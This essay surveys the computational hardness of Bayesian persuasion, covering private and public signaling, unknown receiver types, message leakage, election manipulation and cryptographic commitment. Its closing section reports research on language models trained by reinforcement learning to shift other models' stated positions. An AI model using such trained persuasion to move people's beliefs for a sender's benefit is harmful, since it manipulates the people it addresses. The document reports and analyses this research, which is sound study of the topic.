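$$\text{public:}\quad \sum_\theta \mu(\theta)\,\varphi(S\mid\theta)\,u_i(\theta)\ \ge 0 \quad\text{for every } S \text{ and every } i \text{ in } S$$

A receiver who sees only her own message knows how often she hears "yes" in each state, but not who else hears it. Her recommendation therefore only has to be worth following on average, which takes one constraint per receiver. If the message is public, she sees everyone's recommendations, so following hers has to be worthwhile for every list that tells her "yes". With 30 receivers, there are 30 constraints in the private case and about 16 billion in the public one.

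The private program still has an unknown for every set of receivers. To deal with this, Dughmi and Xu give each receiver a weight αᵢ. In each state, the sender looks for the set of receivers that maximises his own payoff plus the sum of their gains, each multiplied by that receiver's weight. They prove that an efficient algorithm for private persuasion exists exactly when one exists for finding the best set under any weights.

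That choice is easy for several common kinds of payoff. If the sender earns a fixed margin on each sale, he can treat a million customers as a million separate single-receiver problems. If he cares only how many people say yes, he can take the best receiver, the best two and so on, and compare the totals. The choice is also easy if his payoff is supermodular, which means that persuading a receiver adds at least as much to it when more of the others are also persuaded. This happens when unit costs fall as production grows.

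Private and public messages differ most when the sender earns a margin on each sale. Dughmi and Xu prove that a sender who must use one public message can't efficiently guarantee any constant fraction of his optimal payoff unless P = NP, even if that payoff is just the number of receivers he persuades.

Elections show the same difference. *Persuading Voters* (Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti, 2020) proves that a sender with private messages can efficiently compute his best scheme, whether his candidate needs a fixed number of votes or the most votes. With 100 voters, 10 states and a threshold of 51 votes, the paper's linear program for the fixed-number rule has about 53,000 unknowns, although there are 2^100 possible sets of supporters.

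With a public message, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fraction of the best achievable chance of winning unless P = NP. In the hard elections that Castiglioni and colleagues construct, some voters each accept only certain positions. The other voters' preferences ensure that the candidate can win only if the message leaves exactly q positions equally likely and at least k voters of the first kind accept all q. Deciding whether the candidate has any chance therefore means deciding whether k of these voters share q acceptable positions, which is NP-hard. An algorithm that guaranteed any fraction of the optimum would solve this problem. The theorem assumes that voters never overlook a loss, however small, whereas the bound that relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis did not.

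### When extra receivers are worth less

Private persuasion is harder if the sender's payoff is submodular, meaning that persuading one more receiver adds no more to his payoff when he has already persuaded a larger group. A marketer who wants influential people to spread the word has such a payoff, because their followers overlap. Babichenko and Barman (2016), in *Computational Aspects of Private Bayesian Persuasion*, give an efficient method that achieves 1 − 1/e (about 63 percent) of the optimum when there are two states. They also prove that guaranteeing a larger share is NP-hard. Dughmi and Xu extend the method to many states with an arbitrarily small additional loss.

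With two states, the sender can easily get this share by persuading each receiver as often as possible, without coordinating the messages. The adviser would toss a separate coin for each programme to decide whether to praise an average student. At least one programme would then hear praise for three quarters of average students, so he would succeed in five sixths of all cases, whereas with coordinated messages he would always succeed. With many states, rules that don't depend on what the sender wants can do much worse. Dughmi and Xu show that with 101 states, no such rule guarantees more than a tenth of the optimum.

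Near-optimal public messages can be easier to compute than near-optimal private ones. *On the Tractability of Public Persuasion with No Externalities* gives an efficient method that comes within any fixed percentage of the best public scheme, if the sender's payoff is submodular and doesn't depend on the state, and if receivers overlook a small loss. The same paper proves that no such method exists for private messages unless P = NP. A platform with a private channel can still do at least as well as one limited to public messages, because it can send everyone the same message, and the private optimum may be several times the public one.

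### A receiver the sender doesn't know

The previous section's near-optimal methods for a single receiver assume that the sender knows the receiver's payoffs. In *Online Bayesian Persuasion*, Castiglioni, Celli and colleagues (2020) instead assume that he knows only a list of equally likely types she might be, each with its own payoffs. They prove that, when payoffs lie between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard even to come within 0.99 of the optimum. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any constant fraction of the optimum either. Premise 2 is therefore true in the worst case even for one receiver, if the sender doesn't know her type.

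The difficulty is similar to that of public messages. Every type would read the same message and might react differently, so each message is in effect a list of recommended actions, one for each type. With 10 actions and 20 types, there are 10^20 such lists.

*Bayesian Persuasion Meets Mechanism Design* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti, 2022) shows that the problem becomes easy if the sender can ask the receiver her type. He publishes a menu with one signaling scheme for each type, then uses the scheme for the type she reports. He has to design the menu so that she does best by telling the truth.

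This works because the sender needs only one message per action in each scheme, as in the ordinary model. If two messages both lead type A to buy, he can merge them without affecting her. The merged message gives less information to a type B who pretends to be type A, so pretending becomes no more attractive. With 20 types, 50 states and 10 actions, the sender can find the best menu by solving a linear program with about 14,000 unknowns.

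### Inferring a type instead of asking

A platform seldom asks people how easy they are to persuade, but it may be able to infer this from their behaviour. If the inference is reliable, the platform gains more than it would by asking, because it doesn't have to give people a reason to answer honestly.

Suppose a third of a shop's products are good, and 900 shoppers each consider one. Half of the shoppers are casual and buy if the product is at least 50 percent likely to be good. The others are sceptics and require 75 percent. If the shop can tell them apart, it can tailor its recommendations and sell to 300 casual shoppers and 200 sceptics. If it has to ask shoppers which type they are, casual shoppers have a reason to claim to be sceptics, since sceptics get more accurate recommendations. The shop then does best by giving everyone the recommendations designed for sceptics, which sells 400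 products, the same number it could sell without asking. In this example, being able to tell the shoppers apart raises sales by a quarter.

A platform that recognises each customer's type also avoids the computational problem, because it can solve one ordinary persuasion problem per type and reuse the solution for every customer of that type. *Learning to Persuade on the Fly* (2021) makes a similar point about a sender who has to learn the prior from experience. Its method extends easily to different types of receiver if the sender observes each receiver's type before making a recommendation, but it stops being efficient if the sender can neither observe the type nor ask the receiver for it.

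Imperfect inference can be enough. If a platform's records narrow a customer down to three types, there are only 1,000 lists of recommendations for 10 actions, few enough for an ordinary linear program. If the platform is 95 percent sure of a single type, it can use the best scheme for that type. No other scheme does better with that type, so any shortfall comes from the other 5 percent of cases and is at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The hardness theorem relies on many types being equally likely, so it doesn't apply to a platform with a confident and accurate guess.

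However, the platform needs the data before it sends its message. Castiglioni and colleagues prove that the problem stays hard in a repeated version where the sender learns each receiver's type just after she acts, because the next receiver may be of a different type. Past purchases therefore help a platform persuade a returning customer but may not help much with a new one. *Optimal Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Online Bayesian Persuasion* (Bernasconi, Celli and colleagues, 2023) gives an efficient algorithm for the repeated problem when each receiver reports her type in advance. The algorithm's average shortfall against the best fixed strategy in hindsight has a guaranteed upper bound that roughly halves each time the number of rounds quadruples.

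Inferred types could be less useful than this suggests. A type in these theorems specifies how a person values every action in every state, but purchase records reveal only part of that, and how accurately platforms can infer the rest is an empirical question. Customers may also change their behaviour once they realise that it affects what they see. A casual shopper who browses like a sceptic to get better recommendations is in effect making a false report, so the platform again has to give customers a reason to be honest.

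Persuasion can be computationally hard even with private channels if the sender doesn't know the receivers' types. *Multi-Receiver Online Bayesian Persuasion* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and colleagues, 2021) studies many receivers who each have a small, fixed number of possible types. The sender's problem becomes intractable even for payoffs that are easy to handle with known types, namely those that are supermodular or depend only on how many receivers he persuades. With submodular payoffs, he can still get 63 percent of the optimum. If the receivers report their types, he regains the guarantees for known types, but the algorithm's running time grows with the number of combinations of types that can occur. Thirty receivers who each independently have one of two types can form more than a billion combinations.

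The table shows what an efficient algorithm can guarantee in the worst case, assuming that receivers don't affect one another's payoffs.

| Sender's payoff | Public message, types known | Private messages, types known | Private messages, types unknown | Private messages, types reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends only on how many say yes | No constant fraction | The optimum | No constant fraction | The optimum |
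| Supermodular | No constant fraction | The optimum | No constant fraction | The optimum |
| Submodular | No constant fraction, unless receivers overlook small losses | About 63 percent | About 63 percent | About 63 percent |

### Few states and similar receivers

A sender without private channels can still have an easy problem if there are very few states. With two states, such as a good or a bad product, a public message moves everyone's belief to a point between 0 and 1. If each of 100 voters has a threshold in that range, the thresholds divide it into at most 101 intervals, and all beliefs within an interval produce the same votes. The sender therefore has to consider at most 101 outcomes instead of 2^100. With three states, beliefs form a triangle, which 100 voters divide into at most 5,051 regions. *On the Tractability of Public Persuasion with No Externalities* proves that this method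 finds the best public scheme in polynomial time for any fixed number of states and any payoff, provided that there are no exact coincidences among the receivers' preferences. The number of regions grows quickly with the number of states, and ten states can produce about two trillion. Having few states also makes the problem tractable when there is a single receiver of unknown type.

A sender may not need private channels when the receivers are similar. If the prosecutor earned a fee for each vote to convict, he could get 600 votes from the three judges with either public or private messages. He could therefore solve the problem for one judge and announce the result to all three. Private messages gave him more convictions earlier only because a third vote was worth nothing to him.

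Platforms may also benefit from the way people use automated advice. The obedience constraint assumes that a receiver evaluates every recommendation separately. Someone who uses a navigation app may instead decide once whether to follow it, depending on whether it helps her on average. *On the Tractability of Public Persuasion with No Externalities* shows that the best public scheme for such users is computable in polynomial time exactly when the sender can efficiently maximise his payoff minus a fixed amount for each receiver. Payoffs that depend only on the number of users meet this condition, so a platform with such a payoff avoids much of the difficulty of public messages if its users decide this way.

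### When receivers talk to one another

Private schemes can fail badly if people compare messages. In the example with three judges, no judge ever hears "innocent" about a guilty defendant, so the message proves innocence. If the judge who hears it tells either colleague, that colleague also votes to acquit, and the prosecutor loses all 150 wrongful convictions. This leaves him with 100 convictions, half of what he could have had with a public message.

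*Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang, 2025) gives a similar example with three buyers, one of whom is extremely sceptical. When the product is bad, the seller's best private scheme earns him about 0.9, but only 0.002 if the sceptic shows her message to the others. He can protect himself by sometimes withholding recommendations even when the product is good, so that a missing recommendation no longer proves that it is bad. He then has to recommend bad products less often, and earns about 0.22 from them whichever single message leaks.

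This protection lowers the sender's payoff more as leaks multiply. If each receiver may see k other people's messages, a scheme whose recommendations receivers still follow can reduce the sender's payoff by a factor of about 2^k when payoffs are supermodular and about k when they are submodular. In some cases, a number of leaks proportional to log n, on the order of ten for 1,000 receivers, is enough to make private persuasion among n receivers no better for the sender than public persuasion. Random leaks usually do less damage. If one of the three buyers, chosen at random, shares her message, the seller can keep about two thirds of his payoff by no longer trying to persuade the sceptic.

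Leaks matter more for some senders than for others. A shop that earns a margin on each sale to similar customers loses little if they compare recommendations, since it could have sent them all the same one. A campaign that tells different voters different things loses more if they compare messages. If a law required it to publish every targeted message, and voters read them, it would face the public persuasion problem, in which all voters see the same information. That problem is less rewarding for the campaign and harder to compute.

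### When receivers care what others do

The easy cases also assume that each receiver cares only about her own choice. Suppose the three judges care about the verdict instead of their own votes. A judge's vote then matters only if her colleagues disagree. Under the prosecutor's private scheme, her colleagues agree about every guilty defendant. A judge who hears "guilty" therefore knows that if her vote matters, the defendant is innocent, so she votes to acquit. The prosecutor can instead say "guilty" to exactly two judges whenever he wants a conviction, whether or not the defendant is guilty. But a judge then follows the message only if it is true at least half the time when her vote matters, so he again gets 200 convictions.

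When people join a social network, choose a route through traffic or buy a product that is useful only if their friends have it, their payoffs depend on what others do. *Persuading Voters* describes problems in which receivers affect one another's payoffs as largely intractable, even in very simple settings. So premise 3 is more plausible for a platform that tries to coordinate a crowd than for one that sells to individuals.

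Correlations between receivers' circumstances are less of an obstacle. A platform can treat each customer separately if its payoff is a sum over customers, even if their circumstances are correlated. If it needs to persuade a majority, it has to consider all their circumstances together, and there may be too many combinations to list. Dughmi and Xu show that the sampling method for one receiver extends to private messages, with the same kind of small losses, however correlated the receivers' circumstances are.

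## What elections and cryptography show about hardness as protection

In 1989, voting theorists developed their own version of the protective argument by proving that some voting rules are hard to manipulate in the worst case. Later researchers checked how often the hard cases arise, which is the kind of evidence required to support premise 3. Cryptographers successfully rely on hard problems every day, and their methods show what else is required before a hardness result can protect anyone.

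### Making elections too hard to manipulate

A voter manipulates an election when she misreports her preferences to get a result she likes better. For example, a supporter of a hopeless candidate may rank her second choice first. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that if at least three candidates can win, every voting rule except dictatorship by one voter sometimes rewards this. In *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (1989), Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick replied that a voter can't cast a false vote that helps her if she can't find one. They looked for a rule under which counting the votes is easy but finding such a vote is hard.

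Many familiar rules fail this test, even if the manipulator has to make a particular candidate win. If she knows how everyone else has voted, she can put her candidate first, then fill each lower place with any remaining candidate who wouldn't overtake him from that place. If she gets stuck, no vote she could cast would make him win. This fast procedure works for plurality voting, the Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking, and Copeland's rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests each candidate wins.

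It doesn't work for a variant that chess federations use to break ties. Among candidates with the same Copeland score, the winner is the one whose defeated opponents have the highest total score. Ranking a candidate higher can then help everyone who has beaten him. Bartholdi and colleagues prove that manipulating this rule is NP-hard by encoding a logical formula like those in 3-SAT as an election. Each variable has two candidates, one for "true" and one for "false", who are tied with each other until the manipulator votes. Each clause has a candidate who has beaten three of these, and who catches up with the manipulator's favourite if all three win their ties. The favourite is the sole winner only if, in every clause, at least one of the three loses, so finding the right vote amounts to satisfying the formula.

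Bartholdi and Orlin soon proved that the single transferable vote (STV) is NP-hard to manipulate too. This rule, which Ireland uses to elect its president, eliminates the candidate with the fewest votes in each round and passes those votes to the next choice on each ballot.

Bartholdi and colleagues anticipated most of the later criticism. They conceded that real elections might have a structure that makes them easy to manipulate, and that good heuristics might exist. They would have preferred a rule that was "dependably hard" to abuse, but thought complexity theory could not yet prove that any rule met that standard.

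### How often manipulation is easy

Conitzer and Sandholm (2006), in *Nonexistence of Voting Rules That Are Usually Hard to Manipulate*, describe a simple method for a group of manipulators. The group first works out who would win, say Ann, if it voted in some arbitrary way. For each other candidate in turn, it then works out who would win if all its members ranked that candidate first and Ann last, and it stops when the winner changes. The method finds every result the group can bring about, provided that the group can make only two candidates win and that supporting a candidate doesn't hurt that candidate. If 95 percent of manipulable elections meet these conditions, no more than 5 percent can be hard to manipulate.

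Most manipulable elections probably meet these conditions. As votes accumulate, the candidates' scores spread out, so a few votes can seldom decide between the top two candidates, and much more rarely among the top three. Conitzer and Sandholm drew 1,000 manipulable elections for each of several settings, treating votes as noisy estimates of a correct ranking. With three candidates, one manipulator and moderate noise, the share that met the conditions approached 100 percent for every rule they tested as the number of voters grew into the hundreds. Even with completely random votes, it exceeded 70 percent. They call worst-case hardness a "leaky barrier" at best, though presumably better than nothing.

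*Junta Distributions and the Average-Case Complexity of Manipulating Elections* (Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2007) considers coalitions whose members' votes have different weights, as shareholders' votes do. Manipulating the Borda count is then NP-hard even with three candidates. The hard cases, in which the coalition has to divide its votes in one very precise way, are rare. Procaccia and Rosenschein designed a distribution to favor difficult elections, and proved that a fast greedy method seldom fails on it if there are few candidates.

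In 2008, Friedgut, Kalai and Nisan began a series of theorems about voters who choose their rankings at random. The full version, *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011), proves that if every ranking is equally likely, a random voter who submits a random ranking benefits with probability at least a constant divided by the number of voters. The exceptions are rules that are close to dictatorship or hardly ever elect one of the three candidates. Computation is not an obstacle with three candidates anyway, because a voter can try all six rankings.

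For four or more candidates, Friedgut and colleagues cite a theorem by Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel about rules that treat all candidates alike. If n voters choose among m candidates, a random change to four neighbouring places in a random voter's ranking succeeds with a probability of at least

$$\frac{\epsilon^2}{10^9\,n^4\,m^{34}}$$

where ε measures how far the rule is from dictatorship. Complexity theorists count this as a substantial probability because it shrinks only polynomially. But with 100 voters and ten candidates, the theorem guarantees less than one success in 10^51 attempts. Friedgut and colleagues give three reasons why the computational barrier is not completely hopeless. Real votes may be far from uniformly random, the theorem covers only rules that treat all candidates alike, and perhaps only a few voters in each election can find a manipulation efficiently.

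### Walsh's experiments

In *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*, Walsh (2010) measured how much computation it takes to manipulate an election. He gave a single voter full knowledge of the other votes and a randomly chosen candidate to support. He varied the numbers of candidates and voters up to 128 and generated 1,000 elections for each combination. For each election, his program searched until it found a vote that would make the chosen candidate win or proved that there was none.

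For an earlier program of this kind, the best guaranteed upper limit on the effort grows by 62 percent with each additional candidate, or by a factor of more than 10^26 for 128 candidates. In Walsh's elections with random votes and a fixed number of voters, the effort grew by about 0.8 percent per candidate. With 128 candidates and 128 voters, the search took an average of three minutes on a desktop computer of the time. Searches took longest with many candidates and many voters, but one voter then has hardly any chance of changing the result.

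Walsh got similar results with correlated votes and with votes from two real decisions. In one, ten teams of scientists ranked 32 trajectories for a NASA spacecraft, and in the other, a university committee chose whom to hire. These results are limited evidence about real elections, because to simulate 128 voters he had to draw repeatedly from the ten teams' rankings.

In an earlier paper, *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?*, Walsh (2009) searched for difficult cases. Each voter vetoes one of three candidates, votes are weighted, and the candidate with the lowest total weight of vetoes wins. A coalition has a moderate chance of deciding the result if its size is close to the square root of the number of other voters. In many NP-hard problems, the hardest cases lie in a similar middle range, where the answer could go either way. Walsh tested 10,000 elections for each setting,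 and his program solved all of them with very little search, even in the middle range.

Walsh found hard cases only by making the election almost perfectly balanced. Suppose a coalition wants C to win, but all the other voters, with a total weight of 1,000, have vetoed C. The coalition's own votes have a total weight of 2,000, so C wins only if the coalition casts exactly 1,000 against A and 1,000 against B. If its members' weights are large and irregular, finding such a split can take a very long search. Now suppose one independent voter with a weight of 50 joins the election. If this voter vetoes A, the coalition needs only 950 against A and 1,000 against B, so it has 50 to spare. If the voter vetoes C, the coalition needs 1,050 against each, which is more than it has. Walsh found that one random vote made the problem easy again, as long as it weighed about as much as a typical coalition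 member's.

Walsh (2010) sums up both studies in *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?* and reports that almost all of the many millions of elections examined were either easy to manipulate or easy to prove safe from manipulation.

### The defence of worst-case results

In *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control*, Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2008) still consider worst-case proofs a necessary first step, since there is no point in asking how often a problem is hard if a fast algorithm always solves it. They also criticise the results on how often manipulation is hard, because these depend on particular distributions and do not show that manipulation takes polynomial time on average.

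The last objection depends on the distinction between being right most of the time and being fast on average. Suppose a method solves 999 elections out of 1,000 in one second each, but takes 2^100 seconds on the last one. The method is almost always quick, but its average time is longer than the age of the universe. Erdélyi, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2008), in *Frequency of Correctness versus Average Polynomial Time and Generalized Juntas*, give an extreme example by encoding the halting problem so that at most one input of each length has the answer "yes". A program that always answers "no" is then almost always right, even though no algorithm can solve the encoded problem.

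Erdélyi and colleagues also examine the conditions that Procaccia and Rosenschein use to define a difficult distribution, three of which are meant to apply to problems other than voting. They show that a distribution can meet all three and still be easy, by constructing one for logical formulas on which a fast algorithm is nearly always right. Anyone who treated the three conditions as a sufficient test of difficulty would have to conclude from this that satisfying formulas is easy under almost any natural distribution, which few experts believe. The example doesn't refute the voting theorem, which uses two further conditions.

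These points about complexity theory are sound, but they don't restore the protection. A manipulator doesn't need a method with a good average running time, because she can vote honestly in the rare election that would take too long to manipulate. The objection about distributions is more serious. A method that works on random votes might fail on real ones, and ten teams' rankings of spacecraft trajectories are not enough evidence to show whether it does.

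### What carries over to persuasion

The voting results show that an NP-hardness proof is weak evidence for premise 3. STV is NP-hard to manipulate, yet Walsh found manipulation easy in nearly every election he tried. But the results don't show that premise 3 is false for persuasion. Conitzer and Sandholm's method works because a coalition can usually choose between only two winners, whereas a shop chooses among infinitely many signaling schemes.

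Large numbers sometimes help a sender as they help an election manipulator. Many independent votes spread out the candidates' scores, and many independent products make it likely that at least one suits both the shop and the customer. The adviser with 20 stocks can almost always recommend a moderate one, but that example is unusually favorable because all his stocks look alike beforehand.

In one respect, hardness protects receivers from persuasion less than it protects elections from manipulation. Faliszewski and Procaccia (2010), in *AI's War on Manipulation*, illustrate the gap between theory and practice with the problem of splitting numbers into two groups with equal sums. The problem is NP-hard, but efficient methods solve it when the numbers are small and otherwise get as close to an equal split as anyone likes. In Walsh's balanced election, a nearly equal split is useless because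 C still loses. A splitting problem also underlies the proof that persuading a careless receiver is NP-hard, but there a random split is nearly as good as a perfect one. Many of a platform's goals, such as sales or viewing time, can also be partly achieved. Winning an election with a public message is closer to Walsh's case, because losing by one vote is as bad as losing by thousands.

The two fields also assume that the manipulator knows a lot. Most of the voting results assume she knows everyone else's vote. Dey (2016), in *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice*, shows that for many common rules, manipulation becomes intractable if she has only partial knowledge of the votes. Persuasion similarly becomes harder if the sender doesn't know the receiver's type, which is one reason a platform's data matters so much. Dey also finds cases in which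 manipulation is hard but detecting it is easy. If something similar is true of persuasion, auditors might be able to recognise a manipulative scheme without being able to design one.

Dughmi did prove an average-case result for persuasion, about networks with hidden cliques, but he constructed those instances for the proof. A counterpart to Walsh's experiments would use real catalogues and customer records, gradually increase the number of products, and compare what the best scheme found by an exact solver earns with what a simple rule earns. This comparison would matter more than the solver's speed, since a shop has no use for an exact solution if a simple rule earns 99 percent as much. Neither the hardness theorems nor experiments on voting can replace such a study, which someone may already have done.

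### Why hardness works in cryptography

Bartholdi and colleagues compared their goal to cryptography, where reading a message should be easy for the intended recipient and hard for everyone else. Cryptographers meet several conditions that election designers could not.

In cryptography, the person who needs protection chooses the problem the attacker has to solve. To make one common kind of key, she picks two large prime numbers at random and multiplies them. As far as anyone knows, nearly every product she could get this way is hard to factor. The method would be no use to her if only some keys were hard to break. An election authority can choose the voting rule, but as Conitzer and Sandholm point out, it can't choose the distribution of voters' preferences.

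Receivers have even less control over the sender's problem. A shop's problem depends on its stock and its customers, and the shop can simplify it by displaying fewer products. A regulator could decide what kind of problem a platform faces, for instance by requiring that all its messages be public. But the particular instances would still come from the market, and nobody on the receivers' side can arrange for a shop's customers to resemble a network with a hidden clique. Even a hard kind of problem can have mostly easy instances.

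A nearly correct guess is also useless to a codebreaker. If one digit of a guessed key is wrong, a good cipher produces gibberish, with no sign that the guess was close. In persuasion, an approximate solution can still be useful. The star scheme for identical products, for example, earns a seller at least 63 percent of the optimum. A small error can ruin a persuasion scheme in one case, when a prosecutor calls slightly too many innocent defendants guilty and so wins no convictions. But the prosecutor knows where that threshold is and can stay below it by telling the truth slightly more often, whereas a codebreaker has no similar way to make a small error harmless.

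Finally, cryptographers can add far more work for an attacker than for themselves. Doubling the length of a key gives its user somewhat more work but makes the best known attacks enormously slower. Customers can't lengthen a shop's catalogue, and a longer one might not help them, since the adviser's task was easier with 20 stocks than with two.

Adding a cryptographic puzzle to another activity doesn't solve the problem either. Conitzer and Sandholm mention a voting rule that counts a ballot only if part of it encodes the solution to a hard factoring problem. This rule is always hard to manipulate, but voting honestly under it is just as hard. A law that made platforms solve a puzzle before sending each message would obstruct accurate recommendations as much as manipulative ones.

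Building the kind of barrier Adams wants against persuasion would first require finding a task that is hard for nearly every real sender, useless to complete only approximately, and unnecessary for honest communication.

### Using cryptography to bind the sender

Cryptographic hardness can also make a sender keep his promise. The prosecutor's best scheme calls a random half of the innocent defendants guilty. Suppose a machine draws his messages and attaches a certificate that each one came from the announced rule. But if he sees each message before the judge does, he can discard every "innocent", and if nobody counts the draws, he can run the machine again until it produces "guilty". The judge then hears "guilty" about all 300 defendants, each time with a valid certificate.

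Azar (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Cryptography*, studies how to prevent this. His main example is a regulator who tests whether banks could survive a crisis. Revealing too little lets weak banks carry on as before, while revealing too much can cause depositors to panic. The best policy may therefore be to disclose results partly at random, but the regulator will be tempted to suppress a random outcome it dislikes.

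Azar's solution hides the message from the sender. The receiver gets the message and proof that it came from the announced rule, while the sender learns only the state. In one version the sender may refuse to take part after seeing the state, but he must decide before the message is drawn, and everyone can see that he has refused. A prosecutor could withdraw whenever a defendant was innocent, but the judge would soon infer innocence from his withdrawal.

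Azar proves that this form of commitment is equivalent in cryptographic power to secure two-party computation, which lets two people compute something together without either learning more than the agreed output. The proof uses an exchange called random oblivious transfer. One person receives two random strings of digits. The other receives one of the two, chosen by a coin toss, and learns which one it is but never learns the other string. The first person never learns which string the second received.

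This exchange is a persuasion scheme in which the state is the pair of strings and the sender's rule is to reveal one of them, chosen by a coin toss. Anyone who can run every persuasion scheme while hiding the message from the sender can therefore perform random oblivious transfer.

For the other direction, suppose Alice holds two messages, numbered 0 and 1, and Bob wants to read one without revealing which. They start with a random oblivious transfer, which gives Alice two strings, also numbered 0 and 1, and gives Bob one of them. If Bob's string has the same number as the message he wants, he tells Alice to encrypt each message with the string of the same number. Otherwise he tells her to swap the strings. He can read only the message encrypted with the string he has. His request reveals nothing because, as far as Alice knows, he is equally likely to have either string. Cryptographers proved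 in the 1980s that two people who can do this can carry out any efficient joint computation securely. In particular, they can imitate a trusted mediator who knows the state, draws the message and shows it only to the receiver.

Such protocols exist if certain standard problems, such as factoring large numbers, are hard. P ≠ NP is not known to be enough, because the problems have to be hard for nearly all randomly chosen keys. The protocol doesn't check whether the state it is given is true, so the regulator still needs honest audits of the banks. It also doesn't help a sender find a good scheme, and it can run only schemes that a computer can carry out efficiently. A platform that can't compute its best scheme could still bind itself to a nearly optimal one.

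Azar describes hardness in this setting as a condition for improving welfare. Whose welfare improves depends on how much the receiver already trusts the sender. A judge who believes that the prosecutor is following his announced rule will convict all 300 defendants if he secretly discards every "innocent" message, and she will be right about only 100. Azar's protocol would make her right about 200. A judge who suspects him ignores his messages and acquits everyone, so she is right about 200 without the protocol. In her case, the protocol would raise the prosecutor's convictions from none to 200 without making her right more often.

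In the banking example, depositors can benefit too, because the regulator wants to avoid a panic as much as they do. A platform whose aims conflict with its users' would gain mainly by persuading people who would otherwise have ignored it. How much it would gain depends on how it could communicate without the protocol. In Arieli and Stewart's model, a sender who hides unwelcome test results often does as well as one with full commitment, so the protocol would add little to that sender's power, but it could add a great deal for a sender limited to cheap talk. With a single receiver and a manageable list of states, the protocol would also simplify the platform's computation, because the platform could solve a linear program instead of doing the NP-hard search for a good equilibrium.

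## What heuristic and learned senders achieve

A sender who can't compute his best scheme can still try messages on people, keep the ones that work and vary them. This challenges premise 4 of the protective argument, which is that such a sender has no other way to do about as well. A learned sender does this trial and error automatically. It doesn't need to know the prior or the receiver's payoffs, because it learns from people's responses, which depend on both.

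### Improving a scheme by trial and error

Suppose the prosecutor doesn't know how sure the judge must be before she convicts. He starts by telling the truth about every defendant, and the judge convicts a third of them. Then he announces that he will also say "guilty" for a random 10 percent of the innocent defendants, and the conviction rate rises to 40 percent. He keeps raising that share by 10 percentage points at a time. At 50 percent he wins two thirds of all cases, and at 60 percent he wins none, so he goes back to 50, having found the best scheme without solving a linear program.

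If the prosecutor had started by saying "guilty" for 90 percent of innocent defendants, he would have won no cases. He would have won none at 80 or 100 percent either, so he couldn't have told whether to raise or lower the percentage. A search by small changes can guarantee at most a local optimum, a scheme that no small change improves, and that can be much worse than the best scheme.

*Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) simulates a sender learning how to write recommendation letters while an employer learns whom to hire. With standard methods, which make a message more likely if it has recently paid off, the two ended up in the equilibrium that is worst for both. Presumably the employer had learned to ignore the letters, so small changes to them had no effect. With obedience constraints added, the sender reached his best equilibrium. A real sender could do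 the same only if he knew roughly what the receiver wanted, because the constraints include her payoffs.

Learning from feedback also takes many trials. To distinguish reliably between conviction rates of 64 and 66 percent, the prosecutor needs roughly 4,500 cases under each rule, and a seller with 20 products has far more than one number to adjust. What a sender learns may also not apply to other people. A prosecutor who has learned to make one judge 50 percent sure of guilt will get no convictions from a new judge who wants to be 60 percent sure.

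### Learned senders in the formal model

*Multi-Sender Persuasion* proves that computing a sender's best response to a rival's scheme is NP-hard and that finding an equilibrium among the senders is PPAD-hard in general. PPAD problems always have a solution, but nobody knows an efficient general method for finding it. The paper then uses a neural network to look for equilibria.

In a small example with two senders, the researchers drew 500,000 random combinations of schemes, calculated what each sender would earn, and trained the network to predict those earnings. The senders then repeatedly adjust their schemes in whatever direction the network predicts will raise their earnings. Earnings can jump, as the prosecutor's do between 50 and 60 percent, and ordinary networks smooth over such jumps, so the researchers designed one that can treat the regions on either side of a jump separately.

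Tests of the method covered 1,250 random games with two or four senders and at most ten states, ten messages and ten actions. Senders using it typically earned more than they would have by disclosing everything, and more than they did with two existing kinds of network. In a simulated market with seven firms and one customer, the customer bought something about 70 percent of the time with this method, compared with 60 and 50 percent with the existing networks.

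These equilibria are only local. To check one, the researchers tried random changes that moved no probability by more than 0.005, so a sender might still gain a lot from a very different scheme. They compared their method with other heuristics and with full disclosure, so the results don't show how far the senders were from the best possible outcome. The network's predictions became less accurate as the number of states and actions grew. This might be an early sign of the difficulty the hardness theorems describe, but ten states are too few to tell.

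### Language models that persuade one another

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had language models argue for controversial claims and measured how far they moved other language models on a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. In the main comparison, the receiver was Llama-3.1-8B. The best sender, DeepSeek-R1, moved it by 0.23 points with one message and 1.27 points over three rounds.

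Cheng and You conclude that larger models persuade better, and the most capable models did perform best. But a Llama model with 70 billion parameters gained only 0.44 points over three rounds, compared with 0.42 for the one with 8 billion. Differences in training may explain more of the most capable models' advantage than size does.

They then trained a sender with 3 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the receiver moved in the sender's favour. After training on about 2,700 cases, its gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points, close to that of the 70-billion-parameter model. It was trained only against Llama-3.1-8B, but it also became more persuasive to two models not used in training. Its gain rose from 1.34 to 1.67 points with Mistral-7B, but only from 0.80 to 0.86 with Qwen2.5-7B.

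The choice of receiver mattered more than this training. A single message from DeepSeek-R1 moved Mistral-7B by 1.48 points, more than six times as far as it moved Llama-3.1-8B. Even the small sender moved Mistral-7B by 1.21 points before any training. A sender's score against one receiver is therefore a poor predictor of its score against another, and probably a worse predictor of its effect on people. Cheng and You asked 45 people to judge a sample of the conversations, and they found the receiver's changes of position mostly reasonable, but the sample covered only one pair of models.

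In the formal model, the receiver also has to know the sender's rule. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025), language models state the rule as part of the message. A car seller might say that if the car is bad, there is an 80 percent chance he is lying about it. The buyer can then work out how much to trust his praise.

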